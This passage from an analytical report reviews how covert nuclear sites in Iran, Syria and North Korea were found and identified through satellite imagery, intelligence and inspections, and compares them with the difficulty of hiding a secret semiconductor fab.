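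The published part of that estimate also suggests that the Americans had not identified Fordow by 2007. According to the Arms Control Association's *Secret Iranian Enrichment Facility Revealed*, the estimate concluded that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and it counted covert enrichment as part of such a programme. Officials insisted in 2009 that Fordow did not contradict the estimate. The simplest explanation is that satellites had spotted the tunnels by 2007, when construction was visible, but the three governments were not sure what the tunnels were for until two years later.

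Images of the mountainside could not have provided that certainty. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* describes Iran installing centrifuge infrastructure in early 2009, which it did underground. Several governments also gave the IAEA details of the plant's design, and inspectors later found that these matched the plant. This information must have come from a person, a document, an intercepted message or a hacked computer. The U.S. government believed that only the most senior people in Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about the site, so even extreme secrecy within the organisation had not kept it hidden.

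In the summer of 2009 American leaders asked their intelligence services to work with the British and French on a joint briefing for the IAEA, to be ready by the third week of September. Iran learned that others knew about the plant, though the officials did not explain how. On 21 September it wrote to the IAEA that it was building "a new pilot fuel enrichment plant", but left out the details inspectors would need. The three governments briefed the agency on the 23rd, according to one American document, or the 24th, according to another. On the 25th, in Pittsburgh, their leaders announced the plant's existence.

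On the day of the announcement, outside researchers at the Institute for Science and International Security still had two candidates for the plant, both tunnel sites in military compounds 30 to 40 kilometres from Qom (*Satellite Imagery of Two Possible Sites of the Qom Enrichment Facility*, 2009). Knowing the nearest city and the type of plant had narrowed the search from the whole country to two places, but the researchers could not tell from the images alone which one was the plant.

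Inspectors arrived on 26 October. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009), they found a plant at an advanced stage of construction, designed to hold about 3,000 centrifuges in 16 cascades. Mounting pads, pipes and electrical cabinets were in place, and a utilities building held transformers and chillers, but there were no centrifuges. The inspectors saw every part of the plant, but FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that favours a hard line on Iran, reports that some pipework was gone by their second visit, which made the inspectors suspicious about its purpose.

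Iran had hidden the enrichment plant from the public for 27 to 39 months, counting from Brannan's window. The White House thought the plant was at least a few months from operating. Iran said it would start in 2011, which was more accurate, since enrichment began there around the end of that year.

The discovery of Fordow reduced the IAEA's confidence that Iran had no other hidden plants. Barzashka, in *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, used the performance of the centrifuges at Natanz to conclude that Fordow was poorly sized for making either commercial fuel or weapons, so it might be one of several plants that Iran had planned. Its size might equally reflect the space in the tunnels. Iran told the IAEA that it had no other undeclared plants.

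### Strikes, war and the end of inspections

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. American bombers dropped 12 of their heaviest conventional bombs on Fordow, aiming at a ventilation shaft leading to the centrifuge hall. The Center for Strategic and International Studies' *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (2026) infers from the attack's precision that the planners had detailed intelligence, possibly including blueprints. Some of it may have come from the archive of nuclear documents that Israeli agents took from Iran in 2018. The archive included a plan of Fordow's tunnels, which the Institute for Science and International Security's *Conversion of Fordow* lays over a satellite image of the entrances.

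Satellite images worked well for checking the damage above ground. Rodgers, in *CSIS Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals Possible Signs of Renewed Nuclear Activity*, found almost no activity at Fordow, Natanz or Isfahan in the following months. Iran had not replaced the transformers and generators it lost at Natanz, so the plant could hardly have been running.

Iran's remaining centrifuges are much harder to account for. Inspectors have not been able to monitor centrifuge production since early 2021, so nobody outside Iran can check how many it has made. Iran Watch calculates that if Iran had made 10 percent more machines between then and May 2025 than it installed at its declared sites, it would have more than 1,300 advanced centrifuges in reserve.

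In October 2025 Iran declared that the 2015 nuclear deal had expired. It was already keeping inspectors away from its sites. Days before the June strikes, IAEA head Rafael Grossi had said that Iran was building a third enrichment plant, near Isfahan. He was due to see it when the attacks began. Rodgers infers from images of tunnel entrances north of the city that the plant is probably in the complex there.

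The United States and Israel began a new round of strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026, according to TWZ's *Work At Underground Test Site A New Indicator Of Possible Strikes*. Within days, commercial satellite images showed two hits on the access points of the underground plant at Natanz, according to Reuters' *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says* (2026). On 17 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum in which Iran agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was. A month later President Trump threatened to bomb a mountain two kilometres south of Natanz that neither round of strikes had hit.

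### Pickaxe Mountain

The mountain is Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, which English-language reports call Pickaxe Mountain. Iran announced in 2020 that it would build a centrifuge assembly hall inside it, after a fire destroyed the one at Natanz. Iran had started building the Natanz hall in 2012, above ground and within one of the most closely watched nuclear sites in the world, but the Institute for Science and International Security identified its purpose only in 2017, according to the Institute's *Mysterious Fire and Explosion in the New Natanz Advanced Centrifuge Assembly Facility*.

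CSIS examined six years of satellite images of the mountain, comparing radar images from Europe's Sentinel-1, in which walls and graded roads look brighter than flat desert, with optical images from Sentinel-2. Heavy construction lasted from 2020 to April 2024, and a quieter period followed until January 2026. Since then, radar returns have grown brighter along every road while the amount of bare soil has fallen. CSIS concludes that Iran is surfacing the roads and using them heavily, and has mostly stopped digging. Sharper images from July and August 2026 show new concrete, thicker protection around the entrances and less excavated rock on the ground.

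The images showed that Iran kept building at a high rate after the June memorandum. Satellites can therefore help check a promise to stop construction, even at a deeply buried site.

Satellite images cannot show what the construction is for. CSIS gives three likely explanations: the assembly hall that Iran announced, an enrichment plant, or workshops for weapons-related metal and chemical work like those destroyed at Isfahan. CP24's *Surge in construction at suspected Iran nuclear site* (2026) reports that Western intelligence suspects an enrichment plant, and Ynet (2026) reports an Israeli belief that Iran has moved thousands of centrifuges inside. CSIS can neither confirm nor refute the Israeli claim. The centrifuges Iran first used are only a metre or two long. If a truck carried 50 of them, 3,000 would take 60 trips, which would be hard to distinguish from the other traffic at a building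 site.

CSIS doubts that Iran is enriching uranium there yet, because construction is continuing and it saw no tighter security or different kinds of vehicles. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since in November 2009 Iran was feeding uranium gas into 3,936 centrifuges at Natanz while installing more in the same underground plant. A running centrifuge plant also gives few outward signs. Krawec similarly says that a Chinese breeder reactor could be operating without a visible plume.

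Even the depth is uncertain. Published estimates of 80 to 100 metres rely on the volume of rock that Iran has removed, and CSIS objects that a tunnel produces the same heap whether it runs up, down or level. The volume is also a poor guide to floor space. A hall the size of Fordow's, 3,000 square metres and perhaps 6 metres high, would yield 18,000 cubic metres of solid rock, about as much as 700 metres of plain tunnel 5 metres wide and 5 high. Iran has now cleared away part of the heap, so measuring all of it requires older images.

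The IAEA has asked Iran for information about the mountain and access to it, and has reportedly had no reply. In September 2025 Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, said that satellite images could not show what was happening there and that inspectors should come and look, but his government was refusing to let them in.

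## Syria's reactor at Al Kibar

Syria built its nuclear reactor inside a plain building in the eastern desert, near the Euphrates and Al Kibar, where satellites could photograph it. Iran, by contrast, hid its Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. American analysts found the Syrian building in satellite images in 2005 or 2006, but they could not tell what it was until the spring of 2007, when the United States obtained photographs from inside. Israel bombed the building that September.

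### The reactor and its disguise

The reactor's fuel was natural uranium, which can sustain a chain reaction if graphite slows the neutrons. Carbon dioxide gas would have carried the heat away. While such a reactor runs, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A state can then extract the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing, and make a bomb without building an enrichment plant.

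North Korea has a reactor of this type at Yongbyon that produces 25 megawatts of heat, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and American officials judged that Syria's was about the same size. Each day, these reactors make roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt of heat. In 300 days at full power, a 25-megawatt reactor would make 25 × 300 × 0.9 grams, or about 6.8 kilograms, enough for at least one bomb.

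Much of what the public knows about the disguise comes from *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), in which unnamed intelligence officials answered journalists' questions. They thought construction had begun in 2001. The building stood in a canyon, behind an earth wall that blocked the view from the canyon floor. The main reactor hall looked very like the one at Yongbyon until Syria added thin curtain walls and a light false roof, which made the building look like a large box.

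The cooling system was harder to hide. Yongbyon had a cooling tower, which analysts could check for steam. At Al Kibar, pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank. Pumps would have sent water from the tank through heat exchangers in the reactor building, and a separate pipeline would have returned it to the river. The reactor would have given off nearly twice as much heat as the small fab, but it would have needed only about two cubic metres of water a second, a small part of the river's flow, to limit the water's temperature rise to 3 degrees.

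The site had no power lines because the reactor was not meant to generate electricity. Outside analysts remarked after the raid that it also had no visible air defences. Anti-aircraft missiles in empty desert would have suggested that something valuable was there, but without them the building was easy to bomb.

### Six years of clues

American intelligence learned about the people involved long before it learned about the building. The table follows the officials' account, which gives the dates of some events but not when the Americans learned of them.

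| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| From about 1997 | North Korean nuclear staff and senior Syrian officials begin to cooperate |
| 2001 | American intelligence acquires the information that later reveals this cooperation |
| 2002 | North Korean officials buy equipment for an undisclosed site in Syria and look for a part for a gas-cooled reactor |
| 2003 | American analysts judge that the contacts are probably nuclear, but don't know where the work is |
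| 2005 | They receive signs of a joint project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005–2006 | They search images of the region and find a large unidentified building near the river |
| 2006 | North Korea sends cargo, probably to the same site |
| Spring 2007 | The United States obtains photographs from inside the building |

Without the signs of a joint project, analysts would have had little reason to search that part of the desert. When they went back through older satellite images, the only sharp ones had been taken after the curtain walls went up. The building's resemblance to Yongbyon would have been easiest to see before then. At Natanz, by contrast, a commercial satellite photographed the halls while they were still uncovered.

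The analysts also looked for things a reactor normally needs, such as a large electricity supply, heavy ventilation and above all a cooling system, and saw none of them. By 2008 the officials could also rule out some harmless uses. The site had no fuel tanks or turbines for an oil-fired power station, and no pipes leading away for irrigation or water treatment. Many other explanations remained possible. Syria later called the place a conventional military base, according to The Jerusalem Post, and nothing about the building's exterior was inconsistent with that.

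Syria's purchases were also ambiguous. The country had tried to buy pumps and large quantities of graphite and barite, a heavy mineral that builders add to concrete to block radiation. Syria said they were all for civilian, non-nuclear use. The IAEA (2010) judged that the goods could also have supported building a reactor, and that Syria's account of what it did with the barite did not match other information. Oil companies use barite in drilling mud, so a shipment to Syria, an oil producer, would not have looked strange by itself.

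### The photographs from inside

The officials said only that the United States had "acquired" the photographs. Journalists have since reported that Israel's foreign intelligence service, Mossad, copied them from a computer belonging to Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission. Reports differ on whether this happened in London in 2006 or in Vienna in 2007. In either case, the photographs were taken from the official in charge, so restricting what junior staff knew would not have protected them.

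There were dozens of photographs, taken over time. One showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel before installation, wrapped in small pipes for water to protect the surrounding concrete from heat and radiation. Another showed the top of the vessel before the builders poured the concrete, with vertical tubes for control rods and fuel arranged much like those at Yongbyon. These features showed that the building was a reactor, which could not be determined from its outer walls.

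However, the handheld photographs alone did not establish where the reactor was, and somebody could have passed off pictures of another site as Syrian. The analysts compared them with the satellite images and found that the windows, doors and holes in the walls matched. They also traced a route through the photographs from a crawlspace beside the reactor to a wall, a window and a ventilation duct, and found the same duct coming out of the same window in an overhead image. They used the photographs to build a three-dimensional computer model of the whole plant.

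The satellite images became much more useful once the analysts knew the site was a reactor. They could then identify the pipes and pump house, which could have served many purposes, as the last visible parts of the cooling system. Syria finished them in early August 2007. The officials concluded that no more outdoor work was needed and that the reactor could start at any time, though weeks or months of testing were likely.

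### How sure the Americans were

Before the strike, the intelligence agencies gave President George W. Bush four conclusions, with a different level of confidence in each.

| Conclusion | Confidence at the time of the strike | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The building was a nuclear reactor | High | Photographs from inside, matched to satellite images |
| Syria and North Korea were cooperating on nuclear matters | High | A decade of contacts and visits |
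| North Korea was helping to build this reactor | Medium, higher afterwards | Similar design, equipment purchases, cargo |
| The reactor was for a weapons programme | Low | Lack of any other sensible use |

The officials had only medium confidence in North Korea's role, partly because a similar design doesn't prove that North Koreans supplied it. One journalist pointed out that Yongbyon follows a British design, Calder Hall, which had been available for decades. The officials answered with a photograph of the head of Yongbyon's fuel factory standing beside the head of Syria's atomic commission, in front of a vehicle with Syrian number plates. After the strike, North Korean advisers probably helped Syria assess the damage, which raised the officials' confidence.

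The officials believed that the reactor was for weapons, because it was poorly suited to research and could not produce electricity. But they had found no reprocessing plant near Al Kibar and no sign of work on a bomb, so they relied mostly on inference and gave the conclusion low confidence. The label described how much evidence they had, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a weapons programme was unlikely, which is a risk for any treaty body that uses the same terms.

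The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (2008) claimed there was "good reason to believe" the reactor was not for peaceful purposes, without making the distinction. But Bush later wrote that the low rating was one reason he refused an Israeli request to bomb the site and preferred diplomacy backed by the threat of force.

### The strike and the demolition

Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor early on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Israel did not publicly admit the raid until 2018. Syria denied that the building was a reactor, and the United States said nothing in public for more than seven months. The administration feared that publicity would push Syria to retaliate, so it told only 22 members of Congress that autumn.

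During this silence, outside researchers had to rely on satellite images. In October 2007, the Institute for Science and International Security published pictures of the site and, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, cautiously supported the idea that it was a reactor. The researchers could not be sure, even though they knew that Israel had thought the building worth bombing, which American analysts had not known in 2006.

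Syria started clearing the ruins within days, often at night or under tarpaulins, and blew up the rest on 10 October. The demolition stripped away the lighter walls and exposed the heavily reinforced concrete around the reactor vessel and heat exchangers, in the positions that the American computer model had predicted. Syria then buried the remains, put a metal-framed building on top and began connecting the pumps to a water-treatment plant a few kilometres away.

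The officials made all this public on 24 April 2008. The IAEA's director general told its board on 2 June that the agency had received information about a destroyed reactor, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011). The IAEA, which is responsible for inspecting Syria's nuclear sites, therefore began its investigation nearly nine months after the reactor it needed to examine had been bombed.

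Inspectors visited later that month and took samples, which contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli bombs, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. This explanation was weak because uranium munitions normally use depleted uranium, which has less uranium-235 than natural uranium. Syria then stopped cooperating on the question.

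In 2011 the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, said the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared (UN News, *Syria 'very likely' had an unreported nuclear plant, UN agency chief says*, 2011). The agency's board found Syria in breach of its obligations that June. But the IAEA (2012) could not reach any conclusion about three other places it suspected were linked to the reactor.

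### What inspectors have found since 2024

In 2024 the agency was able to take samples at all three of those places. Samples from one contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some consistent with turning uranium ore concentrate into uranium oxide, according to the Arms Control Association (2025). Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad that December. The new authorities told inspectors that they had no information to explain the particles, but in June 2025 they agreed to cooperate fully.

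On 17 July 2026, Syria wrote to the IAEA about a store of nuclear material that it had never declared. Inspectors visited the store, outside Damascus, in August. *Syria site infrastructure 'consistent with nuclear reactor'* (Zappei, 2026) reports that it held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. The reactor at Yongbyon takes about 50 tonnes of fuel, so Syria had roughly one full load. The inspectors also went to Al Kibar, where excavation had begun and had uncovered cooling equipment that they judged consistent with a reactor's.

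The agency also worked out what the other three places were for, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026). One processed uranium or made fuel. The other two stored construction materials, and Syria had also intended one of them for "planned reprocessing activities". When journalists asked in 2008 where the fuel would come from and where Syria would extract the plutonium, the officials either did not know or would not say. Their inability to identify such places was part of the reason for the low confidence about weapons.

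These discoveries make a weapons programme more likely, because Syria had a full load of fuel and a plan to extract the plutonium, and wanted neither electricity nor research from the reactor. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current head, called this type of reactor "very efficient" at producing material for weapons, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). But the Greek news site Newsbeast (2026) reported that he did not say the programme was clearly military, and that he said he had no mandate to investigate North Korea's part in it. Inspectors have not announced any evidence of work on a bomb itself.

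The board voted unanimously on 9 September 2026 to end the investigation, according to *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (Liechtenstein, 2026). *Syria ends 15-year IAEA safeguards dispute* (Shafaq News, 2026) reports that the vote also lifted the 2011 finding against Syria, and that Syrian and IAEA experts had begun removing what was left of the reactor from under reinforced concrete.

### Finding a building and knowing its purpose

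Detection and identification were separate problems at Al Kibar. American analysts found the building four or five years after construction began and needed roughly another year to work out what it was. The IAEA settled the question for itself only after a change of government in Syria, 19 years after the strike.

More satellite images of the finished building would not have shortened the American delay much, because Syria had designed the exterior to reveal little. An image from the right months of construction, or an earlier source inside the project, might have shortened it more. If the photographs had arrived a few months later, the reactor might already have been running, and bombing it could have spread radioactive material near the river.

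Investigators made the opposite mistake at the Al-Hasakah textile mill, where they thought the layout had revealed the building's purpose. Such errors can happen even when a site's location and history are known. The United States and Israel had spent two years closely watching a Syrian site, called Site 99 in Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026), which appears to be the store outside Damascus. Israeli officials said it held material for the reactor. Yet a week before the inspectors' visit, American officials were still describing the material Syria had found as yellowcake, a powder made from uranium ore, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). The inspectors found finished fuel rods.

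## North Korea's enrichment plants

North Korea enriches uranium at two known sites: Yongbyon, its main nuclear complex, and Kangson, just outside Pyongyang. Foreign inspectors spent years at Yongbyon, and North Korea showed the enrichment plant there to a visiting American scientist in 2010. Researchers found Kangson in satellite images in 2018, about 17 years after construction began, and specialists then disagreed for years about whether it enriched uranium.

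### An empty tunnel and a trail of purchases

In August 1998 The New York Times reported that American intelligence had found a large underground complex at Kumchang-ri, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. Officials suspected it hid a reactor or a plant for extracting plutonium. Either would have broken the Agreed Framework, a 1994 deal in which North Korea froze its plutonium programme. North Korea let a team of Americans in after months of negotiation and American promises of food aid.

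The team visited in May 1999 and found unfinished, empty tunnels. The State Department concluded that they held no reactor or reprocessing plant and did not suit a graphite reactor like Yongbyon's, though it could not rule out some other nuclear purpose. A second visit a year later found nothing new. North Korea could hardly have removed a reactor unseen in the nine months between the newspaper report and the first visit, but it could have removed a small centrifuge workshop, so the visit would have been a much weaker test for enrichment.

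North Korea was acquiring centrifuges during those years. *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020), published by 38 North, an American website on North Korean affairs, traces the programme to the late 1980s, when the country bought vacuum equipment from European companies that also dealt with Iran, Iraq, Libya and Pakistan. According to Lewis and Lair's *A New Enrichment Plant at Yongbyon* (2025), A.Q. Khan supplied P-2 centrifuges, a Pakistani copy of a European design, in the 1990s in exchange for North Korean missiles. In April 2003 French and German authorities stopped a shipment of 22 tonnes of aluminium tubes suitable for the outer casings of P-2 centrifuges.

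American officials concluded from this trade that North Korea was building an enrichment plant. In November 2002 the CIA told Congress that the plant could make enough uranium for two or more bombs a year, perhaps by the middle of the decade. American diplomats said their North Korean counterparts had admitted to an enrichment programme, but North Korea denied this. The Agreed Framework collapsed, inspectors had to leave Yongbyon, and North Korea went back to making plutonium.

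Critics replied that buying parts for thousands of centrifuges does not prove that a working plant exists, since a programme can fail for lack of one special steel or bearing. By 2007 American intelligence agencies had become less certain. An official told the Senate that they had high confidence in the evidence of purchases but only medium confidence that the programme still existed.

In hindsight the CIA's estimate looks close to the truth, because the main building at Kangson went up between 2001 and January 2003. But there is no sign that the agency knew about the building. Panda (2018), in *Revealing Kangson, North Korea's First Covert Uranium Enrichment Site*, thinks the 2002 assessment probably relied on North Korea's attempts to import components. Similar evidence led American analysts to Iran's Natanz plant within about a year of the first digging, but they could not find the plant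 in North Korea.

### The hall that Hecker saw

Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, had visited North Korea six times before November 2010, and each time officials had denied enriching uranium. On 12 November they took him and two Stanford colleagues to the fuel factory at Yongbyon, where control room windows looked down on two long halls full of centrifuges. Hecker had expected a few small cascades, and he called the view "stunning" in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex* (2010).

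Hecker's hosts said each hall was 50 metres long, and he estimated the width at 12 to 15 metres. They claimed the plant had 2,000 centrifuges in six cascades, with a capacity of 8,000 separative work units a year. They also said the centrifuges were already running, which he could not confirm. The plant was meant to make fuel for a small power reactor, but Hecker calculated that after rearrangement it could make up to 40 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, enough for at least one bomb.

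Hecker had been inside the same building in February 2008, when it was a metal fuel rod workshop that North Korea had agreed to disable. Arms Control Wonk's *NORK Enrichment Facility* (2010) illustrates the fuel factory with a photograph of a machine shop emptied of its lathes. According to the IAEA's *Application of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2024), inspectors were at Yongbyon continuously from July 2007 to April 2009. North Korea expelled them that month and, according to Hecker's hosts, began work on the enrichment plant, which took 19 months.

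Outsiders had good reason to look for such a plant, because North Korea had told the UN Security Council in September 2009 that its enrichment experiments had succeeded. Commercial satellites photographed Yongbyon regularly, yet nobody had publicly identified the building. Builders had gutted the interior and renovated the outside, and by the time of the visit the building had a blue roof about 120 metres long. A new roof on an old factory is weak evidence of what is inside. At 200 watts per centrifuge, the figure used earlier for Iran's plants, 2,000 machines would draw about 0.4 megawatts, a thirty-fifth of what the small fab would need.

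On the same visit, Hecker saw the foundations of the power reactor in a pit 40 metres by 50 and 7 metres deep. Researchers had already found the pit in satellite images, although the North Koreans said they had started it only at the end of July. Outsiders watching the complex had therefore noticed the pit within months but missed a finished enrichment plant in an old building. Iran had to dig at Natanz and Fordow, and Syria had to put up a large, box-shaped building in the desert, so analysts had new construction to investigate before they knew what it was, whereas the enrichment plant at Yongbyon gave them none.

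It is less clear what American intelligence knew in secret. Hecker concluded that a second plant of the same size or larger could exist elsewhere and would be hard to detect, since this one had gone unnoticed in the middle of a known nuclear site. He also wondered how North Korea had progressed so quickly. He cites research showing that its technicians had trained at Khan's laboratory and that it had bought through Chinese companies. Practice at another plant would help to explain the speed.

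### Kangson

The public search for that other plant began with a leak in May 2018, when The Washington Post reported that North Korea had a covert enrichment site. The Post cited David Albright of the Institute for Science and International Security, who relied partly on a defector. A second report the next month gave the name American intelligence used for the site, Kangson. Panda explains that this was the colonial-era name of Chollima, a steel town near the capital. Jeffrey Lewis and his colleagues at the Middlebury Institute then examined the large buildings around Chollima and ruled out all but one. An American official confirmed to Panda that they had found the right place.

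The main building measures 50 metres by 110. These are the features the team relied on, with the reasons for doubt that 38 North gave in 2020 and some others:

| Feature | Why it seemed to fit | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the main hall | Room for several thousand P-2 machines | Taller than centrifuges need, and suited to a machine shop |
| No snow on the roof in eight winter images | Heat inside all year | Any heated factory melts snow |
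| Perimeter wall a kilometre long | High security | Weaker than at Yongbyon, similar to other arms factories |
| Monuments, but no publicised visit by a leader | A visit too sensitive to report | Monuments are common at North Korean factories |
| Apartment blocks inside the wall | Housing for specialists | Could house workers of any important plant |

The snow is a good example of how little each feature adds. If the hall held the 3,936 centrifuges that Lewis and Lair now estimate, they would give off about 0.8 megawatts of heat, or some 140 watts per square metre of roof, which is roughly what it takes to heat a draughty workshop in winter.

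Lewis said at the time that his team could not tell whether Kangson was an enrichment plant, only that nothing obvious ruled it out. He had rightly doubted that a building at Al-Hasakah was an enrichment plant. Investigators there had also started with a place name and picked out the largest likely building. The same approach found the right building at Kangson, but in 2018 outsiders had little reason to believe this apart from the official's confirmation.

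38 North went further and argued that Kangson probably made centrifuge parts. The windows suggested an upper floor, where it would be hard to install the heavy concrete pads that centrifuges need. The site had no visible air-conditioning units, unlike Yongbyon. An enrichment plant of that size should also have moved 40 to 60 cylinders of uranium gas in or out each year, but governments watching the site had told a UN panel that they had seen none. A source familiar with American intelligence said there were reasons to think Kangson was enriching uranium but the evidence was not conclusive, according to Reuters' *Mysterious N.Korea site may be building nuclear components, report says*.

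In February 2024 North Korea began adding an annex to the main building at Kangson. 38 North's *Construction at North Korea’s Kangson Facility* (2024) examined the floor plan before the roof was built and judged the rooms too small for centrifuges and more suitable for storage, workshops or offices. That September, state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un walking between rows of centrifuges at an unnamed site. Lewis matched the annex's odd shape and its unusual columns and beams to satellite images of Kangson, according to The Star's *Photos likely show undeclared North Korea uranium enrichment site, analysts say* (2024).

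Daily NK's *Kangson conundrum* reports that even with the photographs, some experts still thought Kim had gone to Yongbyon or a third site, and Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, pointed out that Kangson's buildings seemed to have two or three storeys. But Grossi, the IAEA's head, came to agree with Lewis, and by June 2025 he was calling Kangson an enrichment plant. In August 2026 the IAEA reported signs that enrichment had begun in the annex that January.

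The argument about upper floors is now much weaker, because photographs of a newer North Korean plant show cascades on both storeys, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says*. 38 North had reasoned from how other countries build centrifuge halls, which was sensible but turned out to be a poor guide to this one. An opening in the side of the main hall, which Panda describes as large enough for trucks to drive in, may explain the missing cylinders.

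Even with its own satellites, American intelligence took years to recognise the plant. An anonymous official told Panda that the United States "took note of construction in 2007" but did not suspect a nuclear role until 2010. By then the building had been complete on the outside for seven years, and Lewis thought it might have been operating for nearly as long. If this single source is right, a plant in a suburb of Pyongyang, in one of the world's most closely watched countries, went unrecognised for about nine years after construction began.

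### New halls since 2024

North Korea's recent plants have come to public attention much faster. Beyond Parallel (2025), a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that construction of another building at Yongbyon began in mid-December 2024. Grossi told his board about it on 9 June 2025, when its exterior was barely finished, and said it had "dimensions and features similar to the Kangson enrichment plant". Lewis and Lair, who had also been watching the site, measured a central hall 95 metres long and 24 wide. They noted that halls in the older Yongbyon plant and at Khan's plant in Pakistan were almost exactly the same length.

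In November 2025, satellite images showed six cylinders on the building's roof that looked like heat exchangers, which cool centrifuges, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Pyongyang appears to be modernizing its Yongbyon nuclear complex* (2025). On 3 June 2026, state media showed Kim at a new enrichment plant, again without saying where it was. VERTIC, a British verification group, identified it as the Yongbyon building, and the IAEA reached the same conclusion by comparing the photographs with satellite images taken during construction. The agency thinks the building could hold up to 28 cascades.

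Grossi told the board on 18 November that another extension, this one to the plant Hecker had visited, went up between mid-September and late October 2026. Korea JoongAng Daily's *North Korea's Yongbyon expansion raises uranium output concerns* reports that Lair, who first spotted the extension, thinks it could hold centrifuges and add 37 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year, but he does not rule out offices, control equipment or storage.

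| Building | Work began | First public notice | What settled its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangson, main hall | 2001 | 2018 | State photographs, 2024 |
| Yongbyon, first plant | April 2009 | November 2010 | Hecker's visit |
| Kangson annex | February 2024 | Within weeks | State photographs, 2024 |
| Yongbyon, second plant | December 2024 | June 2025 | State photographs, 2026 |
| Extension to first Yongbyon plant | September 2026 | November 2026 | Not settled |

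All three buildings that analysts noticed quickly were new construction at sites they already suspected, and they could compare them with Kangson. In every settled case, the decisive evidence came from North Korea, which wanted the world to see its centrifuges. A government hiding a chip factory from a treaty body would not publish photographs of the inside.

Outside analysts disagree about how much the plants can produce, even with photographs from inside. Before the photographs of the second Yongbyon plant appeared, Lewis and Lair estimated that it could make 73 to 98 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year. VERTIC later estimated 160 kilograms. It puts the whole country's capacity at about 375 kilograms a year, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026).

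North Korea may have other plants. Panda reported in 2018 that American military intelligence had detected a third covert site, and a South Korean minister said in 2025 that the North was running four enrichment facilities, according to The Straits Times' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026). The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) names Kusong, in the north-west, as a suspected location. Grossi's statement that month mentioned only Kangson and Yongbyon, but the IAEA has had no inspectors in the country since 2009, so its silence about Kusong is not much evidence either way.

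### Working around the satellites

Daily NK, a news site in Seoul with informants inside North Korea, reports that the authorities warned at a briefing in February 2025 that "our enemies' eyes are in the sky". Its unnamed sources say the uranium mill at Pyongsan, which turns ore into concentrate, then began operating and disposing of waste at night to avoid being photographed.

The images that accompany the article support only part of this. They show more light at the mill at 1 a.m. than in earlier years, and more heat in June 2025 than in June 2024. But the article also says that Kim had ordered more production, and extra shifts would produce the same light and heat. Working at night would also do little to hide the activity, since satellites recorded both. The claim about motive depends entirely on the informants, and it concerns a mill, not an enrichment plant.

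India's concealment of its preparations for the May 1998 nuclear tests is a much better documented success. Engineers worked mostly at night and returned their vehicles to the same places before morning, and American intelligence missed the preparations. India had to hide from a small number of satellites for a few weeks, and far more pass overhead today. Once its roof is on, a centrifuge plant has little to schedule apart from a cylinder delivery every week or so. A fab needs chemicals, gases and shift workers every day, so its owner could not schedule the traffic around satellites and would have to disguise it.

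## Ways of hiding a fab, tested against the nuclear record

A secret fab would be harder to hide than a basic enrichment plant in nearly every way that outsiders can measure. The table compares the small and large fabs with a centrifuge plant that could make enough uranium for about one bomb a year.

| | Centrifuge plant | Small fab | Large fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 500 m² | 4,000–10,000 m² of cleanroom | 40,000–100,000 m² of cleanroom |
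| Power | 0.2 MW | 14 MW | 143 MW |
| Water per day | Under 10 tonnes | 1,500 tonnes | 15,000 tonnes |
| Staff | A few dozen | 500 | 3,000 |
| Cost | From $20 million | Over $1 billion for machines | About $11 billion for machines |
| Specialised suppliers | Many, and a state can make its own centrifuges | Five firms for most machines, one for EUV | Same |
| Emissions | Traces of uranium | 1.5 tonnes of CF4 a year | 15 tonnes of CF4 a year |
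| Build time | 19 months at Yongbyon | 20 months to 3 years | 20 months to 5 years |
| One year's output | Uranium for one bomb | 1.8 million AI dies | 18 million AI dies |

The centrifuge column describes the 1,000-machine plant in *Electromagnetic Radiation Emitted from a Small Centrifuge Plant*, with staff and cost figures from *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*. North Korea's 19 months is the time it took to fit 2,000 centrifuges into an existing building. The cleanroom areas are rough estimates. Semiconductor Digest describes a fab with 2,000 machines in 40,000 square metres, or 20 square metres each. At $5 million a machine, the small fab would have about 200 machines and need 4,000 square metres. Scaling down from TSMC's roomier Arizona halls gives about 10,000 square metres.

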